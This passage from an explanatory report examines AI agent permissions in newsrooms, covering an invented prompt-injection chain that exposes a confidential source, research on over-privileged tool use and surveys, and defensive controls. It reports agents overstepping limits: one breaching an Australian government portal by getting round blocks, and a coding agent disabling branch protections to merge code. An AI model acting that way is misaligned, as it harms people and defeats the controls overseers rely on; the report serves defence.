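6. The duty editor receives a tidy summary of the morning's tips, with the planning dispute third on the list.

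Nobody stole a password, and every system enforced its rules correctly. The nurse's employer now has her name.

Taking away any one permission would have stopped this particular leak, but the choices are not equally good.

| Permission removed | What a hostile tip could still do | What the newspaper loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the tips inbox | Nothing, because the assistant never sees it | The assistant's main job |
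| Searching the shared drive | Get the assistant to forward other people's tips | The check for colleagues already on the story |
| Sending email | Distort the summary that the editor reads | Automatic thank-you notes |

Removing email breaks the chain at the fifth step, with little loss to the newspaper. Removing the drive search would have protected the nurse, but it would leave secrets in the inbox exposed, because some people who write to a tips address are confidential sources or soon will be.

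Removing email works only if the assistant has no other way to send information out. The care-home company could still get the information if the assistant had permission to share files with outsiders or to publish, or had a tool that contacts websites of the model's choosing. The newspaper also has to check that it has removed the ability to send email, because Gmail's permission to manage drafts includes it.

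A distorted summary is still a problem, because the planted text might lead the assistant to leave out a genuine tip about the care homes, and the duty editor would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. That harm is smaller than exposing the nurse, and an editor who reads the inbox can discover the omission.

### The confused deputy

The assistant was a confused deputy because it used its own right to search the newspaper's drive on behalf of the care-home company, which had no such right. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which does have permission.

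A person can bypass an access limit through an agent without deceiving anyone. Suppose a freelance journalist can file drafts in the CMS but cannot change live stories, while the newspaper's production agent uses a service account that can. The freelancer spots a wrong date in her published article and asks the agent to fix it. The CMS checks the agent's credential, allows the change and records it under the agent's account. The correction may well be accurate, and the freelancer may not know that she has bypassed anything. But anyone who can talk to the agent can now get round the newspaper's rule that an editor approves every change to a live story.

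Delegated access would have solved the freelancer's case, since the agent would have had only her permissions. It would not have protected the nurse, because the duty editor is allowed to search the drive, and an assistant acting with the duty editor's permissions could still have found the nurse's name. Checking the user's permissions does not protect against instructions that come from somebody else.

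Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation covers both cases. Let *T* be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a request. An agent commits privilege escalation when it takes any action outside *T*. The details of each action count, so in the invented example, searching the drive for the planning dispute belongs to *T*, but searching it for the care homes does not. The assistant's credential permits both searches, but the second is still privilege escalation because the user's request did not require it.

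The definition is hard to apply because nobody has a list of *T* in advance. Ji and colleagues call *T* "oracle-defined", meaning that an imaginary perfect judge supplies it. The definition also misses some harm. The agent that found the redundancy list was carrying out the search the reporter had asked for, so its action was arguably inside *T* throughout.

### Harmless alone, dangerous together

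After losing its source, the newspaper might split the assistant's work between two agents. A triage agent reads the tips inbox and writes summaries to a notes file, but it cannot search the drive or send email. A research agent reads the notes file, searches the drive and emails people outside the newspaper to request documents, but it never opens the tips inbox. Neither agent has the full combination of permissions that exposed the nurse, so a manager reviewing them one at a time could reasonably approve both.

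The newspaper has only added a step to the chain. If the planted text survives into the triage agent's summary, or influences how that agent writes it, the research agent reads the result in the notes file. RK makes this point about a model that summarises an untrusted document for a second agent with write access to a live system. An outsider then gains influence over that system although no one decided to trust them. Ji and colleagues describe a deliberate version of the same problem on phones, in which one app reads Gmail credentials and passes them to another app that has internet access.

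Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is not enough for agents. Least privilege covers what one account can access, but not what becomes possible when that account's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. This gap includes agents that can approve access they don't have themselves. For example, an agent that handles IT requests might be unable to open any source files but able to give another agent permission to open all of them. A review of what the IT agent can read would miss this risk.

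To find such combinations before they cause trouble, Parisel treats the organisation as a tree. The whole company is at the top, at depth 0. In a newspaper, departments such as the newsroom and advertising would be at depth 1, with their folders and systems below. The distance between two items in the tree is

*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both items, and *F* is a number between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. For two items in different departments, *D* is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. For two items in different folders of the same department, *D* is 1 and the distance starts at 0.125.

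The next step is to draw arrows between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

- The first agent can write to something that the second can read, or the two can send each other messages.
- The greatest distance between what the first can write and what the second can read reaches a threshold that the organisation has chosen. For agents that exchange messages, the calculation covers all their permissions.

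Parisel treats every message link between agents as two-way, because a reply can carry a planted instruction as easily as a request can. Following the links from one agent shows which others it might influence, directly or indirectly, and the permissions of those agents count towards its "effective autonomy".

The invented newspaper shows a weakness in the scoring. The notes file and the source files both belong to the newsroom, so the distance between them can't exceed 0.25, even at the highest sensitivity. An advertising agent and a sports agent that share a file could score 0.5 because one handles rate cards and the other reads match photographs. With a threshold of 0.3, the map would show the link between advertising and sport but omit the link that exposes the nurse. This happens because Parisel deliberately limits *F* so that sensitivity never outweighs a boundary between departments,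 but journalists' worst leaks may well cross no such boundary. The newspaper could lower the threshold, or give source material its own branch at the top of the tree, which would raise the distance to as much as 1.

Either way, the result is a list of connections to investigate. Parisel says explicitly that an arrow does not mean information has flowed between two agents, or that one can command the other. Someone at a newspaper with four agents could probably do the same job in an afternoon by listing what each agent reads and writes and looking for overlaps. The formal method becomes more useful when there are too many agents to check by hand, as there may be once reporters start building their own.

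### Why journalists have more to lose

Most organisations can reduce their exposure to prompt injection by limiting what their agents read. An accounts department, for example, might accept invoices only from registered suppliers. But a newsroom that accepted tips only from people it already knew would miss many of its best stories. An anonymous leak is valuable partly because the sender has no official standing. Journalists therefore have to keep reading untrusted documents, but they can keep those documents away from an agent that has access to secrets.

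Newsrooms also have unusually motivated opponents, and fair reporting practice alerts them. Before publishing an accusation, a reporter normally puts it to the person or company concerned. The subject then knows that the newspaper has evidence, that somebody supplied it, and that reporters will open whatever arrives in response.

A leaked source's name is harder to deal with than most stolen data. A bank can cancel a card and an administrator can change a password within minutes, but once a nurse's employer knows she spoke to a reporter, deleting the email that named her doesn't help. The leak may also deter other people who were thinking of speaking to the newspaper. When an agent has access to source material, the chance of a leak therefore matters more than how quickly the newsroom can respond to one.

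False stories are hard to recall because readers share them, other outlets repeat them and search engines keep copies, while the correction reaches only some of the same people. Automated news sites make this worse, because an agent that gathers stories from feeds can republish a mistake before the original newsroom notices it. An agent with access to the CMS can therefore cause harm that continues after an editor restores the correct text.

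The Freedom of the Press Foundation advises journalists to avoid AI agents on any device or network that accesses, shares or stores highly sensitive information. It advises those at lower risk to choose an agent whose maker follows good industry practice and explains how it deals with prompt injection. It says they should never give the agent access to systems holding private information they wouldn't want a service provider to see, or connect it to any account whose abuse could seriously damage their reputation.

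Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of the more ambitious uses of agents, because many small newsrooms run everything on one network and misuse of a CMS login could damage a reputation. The advice is mainly about agents that individual journalists run in their own browsers, with access to their own mail and calendars. A company has more control when it builds an archive assistant with one narrow credential. Still, the guide is right to start with where the sensitive material is and only then turn to the choice of agent.

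### The Medicare portal

The chains described so far begin with access that somebody granted. In June 2026, however, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government system without being granted access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

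*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI says its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

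The agent first tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, it then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, runs this public website. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) on the incident described an agent that met repeated blocks and looked for ways around them. The agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server while still looking for the spending figure.

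Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, but OpenAI's account of what the agent did open has changed. In an email to Services Australia on 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It sent the email another month later to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it the next day. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

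The agent had a research question that a health reporter might easily ask, and answering it should have required only reading. OpenAI expected the model to use only published figures, but whether it went further depended on the websites' controls, which held at the Institute of Health and Welfare but not at the Medicare portal. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's guide describes the same possibility: an agent can exceed its limits simply by pursuing its objective in a way nobody intended. Some security research does not consider this possibility. Ji and colleagues, for example, assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to, but OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach mentions no hostile input.

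This incident is a poor basis for estimating a newsroom's risk, because news organisations mostly use released products, which have safeguards that the experimental model lacked, and an assistant that can only query one archive has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent on the open internet. The number of runs that OpenAI reviewed doesn't give a reliable breach rate either, because the company may have missed some breaches. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The review predicts more incidents and concludes that existing cyber security fundamentals remain essential.

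OpenAI's search of its records also found activity at other Australian bodies, and two of those cases are closer to everyday newsroom conditions. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales supplied credentials to any browser that used it. When the model made requests through the tool, the system returned configuration details and operational logs. At Victoria's health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query information in a reporting system, although Gibson reports that OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.

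Newsroom staff leave credentials in chat messages and in old notes on shared drives. If an agent can read a message containing the CMS password and can also use a browser, it may be able to log in to the CMS. An administrator who checks only the credential issued to the agent would miss this.

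## How common is excessive access, and what has been measured about its effects?

No published study has measured how many agents in news organisations have more access than they need. The closest evidence comes from simulations and from permission records and surveys covering large companies in general. Security vendors paid for most of the records and surveys. The simulations are the most carefully designed, but they test only whether an agent that has both a modest tool and a powerful one will use the powerful one needlessly.

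### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios, each with one task and six simulated tools. Three tools were ordinary, and the other three had broader powers, such as administrator rights or a way round an approval step. Any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios.

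The agent had up to five turns. The ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent could then retry the same tool, try another ordinary one or switch to a powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which it used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one.

Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Models did this much more often when they encountered errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. In a newsroom, a slow content management system could produce the same kind of error on a busy evening.

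One of the benchmark's eight subject areas is media, which covers creating, transforming and distributing media content. Seven of the eleven models had their highest rate of needless powerful-tool use in this area. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool needlessly in 17.7% of media scenarios, compared with 9.7% overall. That is 11 of 62 media scenarios, too few to establish that media work is especially risky.

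Ordinary safety training did little to reduce needless use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its needless use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less willing to do harm, yet its needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because an editor who asks an agent to publish an article isn't asking for anything harmful, so training to refuse harmful requests doesn't apply. Training aimed directly at the choice of tool worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of needless use from 64.9% to 27.0%.

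### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An agent might choose badly because nothing tells it which tool is the most powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

- **No information.** The agent saw the original tool descriptions.
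- **Labels.** Each description ended with a note of the tool's power, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10".
- **Instruction.** The prompt told the agent to use the minimum permissions necessary and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same level first.
- **Labels and instruction together.**
- **Irrelevant labels.** Each description ended with the tool's typical response time, to check whether any extra text would change the agent's choices.

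The table gives the results for the five larger models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The second is the percentage in which it used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | No information | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 77.2 | 19.1 / 73.0 | 9.9 / 53.5 | 2.9 / 39.3 |
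| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 62.9 | 5.7 / 71.3 | 5.0 / 67.3 | 0.9 / 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 87.3 | 5.5 / 76.5 | 3.9 / 69.1 | 1.7 / 57.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 16.0 | 2.4 / 9.7 | 1.5 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 7.9 | 1.1 / 5.9 | 0.7 / 2.0 | 0.9 / 3.3 |

Labels look very effective in the first figures, halving the rate for Qwen3.5-397B and cutting it by more than two thirds for DeepSeek and Kimi. Irrelevant labels did not significantly lower the rate for any model, and they raised DeepSeek's from 18.6% to 30.7%, so the reductions came from the information about power.

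The second figures are less encouraging. With labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 73% of scenarios, and DeepSeek used one more often than before. Most of the improvement came from agents that tried every ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one. The switch was unnecessary, because every ordinary tool in the test worked on the second attempt.

In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and published with a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which then published the article.

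Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Parkinson and colleagues count these tasks as incomplete, though an editor might well prefer an error message to an agent that bypasses the usual checks on a story.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools needlessly in 55.9% of scenarios in the first study but 12.9% in the second, which ran each condition once. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 70.4% and 87.7% of scenarios with the errors present, but in 8.1% and 6.1% when Parkinson and colleagues removed them. Neither team tested the newest models, and both gave agents valid access to all six tools. An agent can't use a tool that its credential doesn't cover, so the practical risk depends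 on how much unneeded access companies grant.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) is the largest study of surplus access, and it covers human workers. Oso and the data security company Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, about 1,500 per worker, and found that the workers used 4% of them in 90 days.

Oso counts a permission as one type of action on one type of resource, so a worker who is allowed to read 500 sales records and reads only one has used that permission in full. The 4% therefore doesn't measure how many individual records people open. That was measured separately, and workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

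The headline figure is also ambiguous. Oso reports that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and that those who do use 17% of their permissions. If all workers had the same number of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7%, not 4%. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes the other 96 workers as people who have active credentials but never open the system. Much of the unused access may therefore belong to unused accounts, which a company can close. The 17% is more relevant to an agent with delegated access, because someone who connects an agent to an application probably uses that application.

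An unused permission can still be necessary. A night editor may go a year without taking down a story, then need to when a court order arrives at 11 p.m. That permission would look surplus in a 90-day record, as would those needed only for election night, the annual accounts or covering for a colleague on leave. Cyera says companies can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing", but neither company describes trying it. A record of use can also make unnecessary permissions look necessary, because agents in the simulations often used powerful tools when ordinary ones would have worked.

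A night editor needs permission to take down a story, but an agent that summarises press releases for her does not. Permission records are most useful for finding differences like this. An administrator can use them to identify which rights to ask about before the agent inherits them, but someone who knows the job has to say whether the agent needs them.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Oso sells software for restricting agents' permissions and Cyera sells software that controls which data AI systems can reach. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, recalls in *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that he promised to shave his head if the research didn't find that workers had far more access than they used. The sample came from organisations that already buy tools for managing access or data. Neray thinks the average company is probably worse, which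 is plausible but untested. Neither company reports separate results for news organisations.

The study also did not measure agents' behaviour. In the simulations, GPT-5.2 had three needlessly powerful tools available in every scenario and chose one first in about 1% of them. This does not support the claim in Oso's press release *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that agents "will exercise every capability available to them", although unused permissions do increase the harm an agent can do.

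*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two other measurements of excess access. In a vendor's analysis, accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions. In a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, 99.8% had excess permissions. These workflows resemble agents more than office workers do, because they run without a person choosing each step.

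### Risky behaviour without an attacker

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports on 74,037 findings from September and October that Pluto Security rated medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% were tool misuse, which Pluto defines as an agent using tools it legitimately had in ways that put data or systems at risk. Less than 1% were prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal. Pluto monitors how its customers use AI, so its data covers agents in actual use, but it also has a commercial reason to show that agents need monitoring.

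In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, and the project's protection rules blocked it. The agent switched the rules off, merged the change and switched them back on. A newsroom agent could similarly bypass a CMS requirement for a second editor's approval if its credential let it change the workflow settings. It could remove the requirement, publish the story and restore the requirement, and the settings would look normal afterwards.

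The 55% is a share of risky findings, not of all the work agents did, so the figures don't show how likely an agent is to misbehave. Pluto also published rates per session, based on automated ratings. In September it rated 10.2% of sessions that produced code as medium risk or higher, compared with 3.2% of sessions that produced other output, such as documents and messages. Newsroom research and drafting are probably closer to the second group.

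The low share for prompt injection is weak evidence that newsrooms are safe from it. One per cent of the findings would be about 740, and the count excludes attacks Pluto failed to detect. Pluto's customers also use many coding agents, which probably read less material from hostile strangers than an investigations desk receives.

Pluto found that 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had at least one session in which permission prompts were off, so the agent could run commands without asking. Heavy use meant at least 1,000 sessions a month that reported a permission setting. One session with prompts off among thousands would put an organisation in the 94%, so the figure gives little indication of how often people turn prompts off.

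### Confidence and practice

Surveys can cover organisations that don't share technical records, but they measure what managers believe or are willing to admit. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access.

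The contrast is a little less stark because the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, as the trade site TechInformed reports. The 33% said that new agents received only the access their task required, while another 38% gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Still, at least 61% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access but did not report limiting new agents to what their task required. Some of them may have been thinking of everything an agent might be asked to do, rather than each task separately.

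The 33% is a share of respondents' organisations. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) and Cequence's own chief information security officer both present it as a share of agents, which EMA did not measure. EMA's survey counts each company once, whether it has two agents or 2,000.

EMA also found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. This includes 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss that staff caught. The effects could range from lost data to damaged reputation, and EMA did not separate them by type or severity. "Outside its intended scope" could also describe either an agent that did something its credential allowed but nobody wanted, or one that got past a technical barrier. A company would fix the first problem by narrowing the credential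 and the second by repairing the barrier.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced somewhat lower figures than EMA's. 53% of organisations said agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. The questions differ, so the gap may reflect wording more than behaviour. Companies that pay for surveys can influence the wording. The vendor Token Security funded another Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questionnaire.

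*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their AI now makes and acts on decisions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. The figure shows that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much authority the AI has. A company could answer yes whether its agent sorts support requests or changes live systems without approval. About three in ten organisations would let an agent change live systems or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

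In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports a similar result from EMA, with 46% unable to easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. These answers cast doubt on the incident figures, because a manager who can't reconstruct what an agent did may not know that it exceeded its scope.

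The 1,100 respondents also named their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. Zorz's article draws on comments from a vice-president at Illumio who would like more organisations to set such limits. Illumio sells software for containing security breaches and stands to benefit if they do, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

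### Teleport's 76% and 17%

Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer infrastructure, commissioned telephone interviews with 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025. According to the resulting report, *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required.

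Teleport (2026) said in a press release that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher incident rate. In *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, Pitts (2026) wrote that least privilege can reduce incident rates "by up to 4.5x". The interviews can't establish either claim, because Teleport compared different organisations at one point in time and did not change anyone's access to see what happened.

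Organisations that use AI more heavily may have both broader permissions and more incidents. Teleport found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments, compared with 33% among the rest, and Pitts suggests that the confident ones are more likely to have deployed complex agents. If heavier use explains that difference, it may also explain part of the difference in incident rates between organisations with broader and narrower AI permissions. Teleport does not report a comparison of organisations with similar levels of use.

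The same people judged both the access and the incidents. A security manager whose agent has deleted a database is likely to decide it had too much access, while a manager with an identical setup and no accident may call the access appropriate. The incident would then have influenced the answer about access, whereas Teleport assumes the access led to the incident.

Across all respondents, 35% reported a confirmed incident and 24% only suspected one. Teleport doesn't show whether the gap in incident rates between the two groups would remain if it counted only confirmed incidents. It also defines AI in infrastructure broadly enough to include automated compliance checks and chat tools for searching company knowledge, so some of the incidents may not have involved an agent.

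Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but their incident rates of 76% and 17%, combined with the overall rate of 59%, imply that about 71% of respondents were in the first group. That leaves around 60 organisations in the second, of which about ten reported an incident. The 71% is close to the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get, so Teleport may have used that question to form the groups. If so, the grouping doesn't show whether the systems had more access than they needed, because an agent that tags the whole archive overnight has to open more stories than any one librarian would.

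Least privilege probably prevents incidents, because a narrower credential blocks some harmful actions by design, but the survey can't show how many. A company could get better evidence by narrowing the permissions of a random half of its agents and comparing confirmed incidents in the two halves over several months.

Teleport is the only one of these vendors to publish a result for media companies. Its media and entertainment group had the lowest incident rate of seven industries, at 36%, while financial services had the highest, at 84%. Teleport doesn't separate news from the rest of media and entertainment, or say how many respondents each industry had. If respondents were split evenly, each industry would have about 29, and a single answer would move its rate by more than three percentage points. All of Teleport's respondents worked at organisations with at least 500 employees, and all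 of EMA's at organisations with at least 1,000. Neither survey covers small local newspapers, where the editor may also be the person who connects the agent to the CMS.

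## How is an agent held to a narrow or read-only task?

Labels and instructions leave a needlessly powerful tool within an agent's reach, so a firm limit has to come from software outside the model.

Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub in their proposal for elastic least privilege. A programmer connects a coding assistant with an older kind of access token, which covers every repository (a project's store of code and files) that the programmer can open. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change something. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, with access to that repository alone. A planted instruction could lead the assistant to misuse any of the other tools and repositories. The researchers cite a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish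 what it found.

A fine-grained token with read-only access to the one repository would have prevented that attack. But the programmer might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work in another repository. Teams have to adjust narrow access as the work changes, or people will replace it with broad access.

Organisations can limit which tools an agent can call, which calls it can make at each step, what values those calls contain, what data comes back, and what access it passes to other agents.

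### Which tools the agent can call

The simplest limit is a short list of tools. The software that runs the agent shows the model only those tools and refuses calls to any others. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an email agent that has to summarise a message. It doesn't need to send, forward or delete anything while it reads a stranger's text, so the tools for those actions should be absent. If the software hides a tool but still runs it when the model calls it by name, the short list provides no security.

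*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version of this limit. The agent runs in a sealed compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can reach). The compartment connects only to the functions the task needs. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the misled model made to functions outside its compartment.

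Limiting an agent to a list of tools can't prevent misuse of the tools on the list, and the list may also be wrong. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, tested a filter that uses a model to pick the tools before the task begins. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 24.3% to 4.6%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 71.1% to 62.8%. An agent can't finish a task if it finds partway through that it needs a tool the model didn't pick.

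### Which calls it can make at each step

Access can also depend on how far the task has progressed. In Iyer and Babu's design, the tool for sending email appears only after a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. A newsroom could similarly give a drafting agent the tool for saving a story only after a fact-checker has marked the notes as complete.

The software enforces this limit by checking a recorded fact, so the limit's security depends on who can change the record. If text in an incoming email can set "recipient confirmed" to true, a planted instruction can unlock the tool. Iyer and Babu tested this case, and their defence failed. The confirmation has to come from a person or a trusted system, never from material that the agent has read.

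Limits on steps shorten the time a powerful tool is available. They don't help once the agent legitimately has the tool, because it could still save the wrong story or write to the right person about the wrong thing.

### What a call may contain

A tool call includes values, called arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the number of the story to edit. An agent may be allowed to send email but not to a particular address.

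*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three agent-building toolkits (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company). All three let developers choose which tools to offer an agent, but none checked by default whether the agent was allowed to use the particular values in a call. Their format checks would typically reject a malformed account number but accept an attacker's real one. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

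This finding concerns the defaults of particular versions. Developers can add their own checks, and the keys Stripe issues also have limits. But a newsroom that commissions an agent built on one of these toolkits should ask whether anyone added such checks. "It can only edit drafts" may mean that the CMS blocks edits to anything else, or only that the developer gave the model a tool called "edit draft", which accepts the number of any story.

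Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which compares the values in each call with lists that an operator has written in advance. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, as well as 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal before trying again. An earlier version wrongly accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value passed a simple comparison with the maximum.

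The model must not be able to alter the lists, because an attacker who could influence the list of approved recipients would not need to defeat the check. The method works only for values that someone can list or measure, such as recipients, folders and amounts. A rule can ensure that a records request goes to the city council, but it can't reliably detect whether the request identifies a source.

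### How much comes back

A search tool can return ten headlines instead of ten full articles, or leave out phone numbers and home addresses. The archive's server or the database enforces this limit before anything reaches the model, so the agent never receives the withheld information and can't repeat it.

An agent can get round a limit of ten results per search by searching a thousand times, unless the server also caps the total. Harmless results can also reveal something sensitive when combined. For example, a date, a hospital ward and a job title may be enough to identify a nurse. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting this kind of accumulation one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

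Some designs let the model handle information that it can't see. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a system that replaces sensitive results with variables, so the model sees only a placeholder for each one. An agent could then move an interview transcript to the right case file without reading it. This suits filing and forwarding, but not summarising, because the agent would have to read the transcript.

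Filtering an agent's output is a weaker substitute for checking each action. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) rates the security of output filters as low to medium, and that of rules that check each action as medium to high. These ratings are qualitative, but they are plausible because a filter can recognise a phone number more easily than a description that fits only one person.

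### What a sub-agent receives

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second should receive no more access than the first has. Shah and Kathrotia note that ordinary software can check this by comparing two sets of rights, without using a model. This rule keeps access from growing but doesn't ensure that it is narrow. If the first agent can read the whole shared drive, it can pass all of that access to an agent whose only job is to check dates.

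*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on coding agents' access before they read any project files or tool results. When the main agent delegates a task, it specifies the role, the task and the access it wants to hand over, but the second agent can't get more than the ceiling allows. Text that arrives later can't raise the ceiling, though it may still influence how much of the permitted access the main agent passes on.

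These checks cover rights, but one agent can pass information to another without passing on any rights, as happened when the research agent received a planted instruction in the triage agent's notes.

### Limits that need no new software

For an agent with one steady job, ordinary administrative tools may be enough.

- **A database account limited to retrieval.** For an agent that writes its own queries, as the Epstein Files Engine does, an administrator could create an account that can run SELECT on three named collections and do nothing else. The account wouldn't stop the agent from retrieving anything in those collections.
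- **A copied or filtered collection.** The newsroom copies its published stories to a separate place and leaves out drafts and lawyers' notes. The agent can't damage the originals or find what isn't in the copy. But if an editor withdraws a story on legal advice, somebody must remember to remove it from the copy as well.
- **A narrowly scoped token.** The token covers one folder or one mailbox. As *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes, the Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when a task needs them. A token can be only as narrow as the scopes that the service offers.
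- **A short-lived credential.** A token that expires after fifteen minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in a log the next day. It gives no protection from an attack that takes place within the fifteen minutes.
- **A CMS role that can save drafts but not publish.** The CMS refuses to publish, whatever the model attempts. An administrator should check for indirect routes, such as scheduling a story, editing one that is already live or changing the approval settings.

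The strongest of these limits remove access altogether. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons. Developers often omit such controls. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of the 35 developers studied limited both the data their agents could access and the tools they could use.

### Progent: rules that change with the task

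Fixed limits poorly suit an agent that may summarise a council report one hour and plan a reporter's travel the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines rules that a language model writes for each task with a check that doesn't use a language model.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow Slack messages only when the recipient is "alice". Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and rules can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule also specifies what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or explain the refusal to the agent so it can try something else.

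Whenever the agent calls a tool, Progent does the following:

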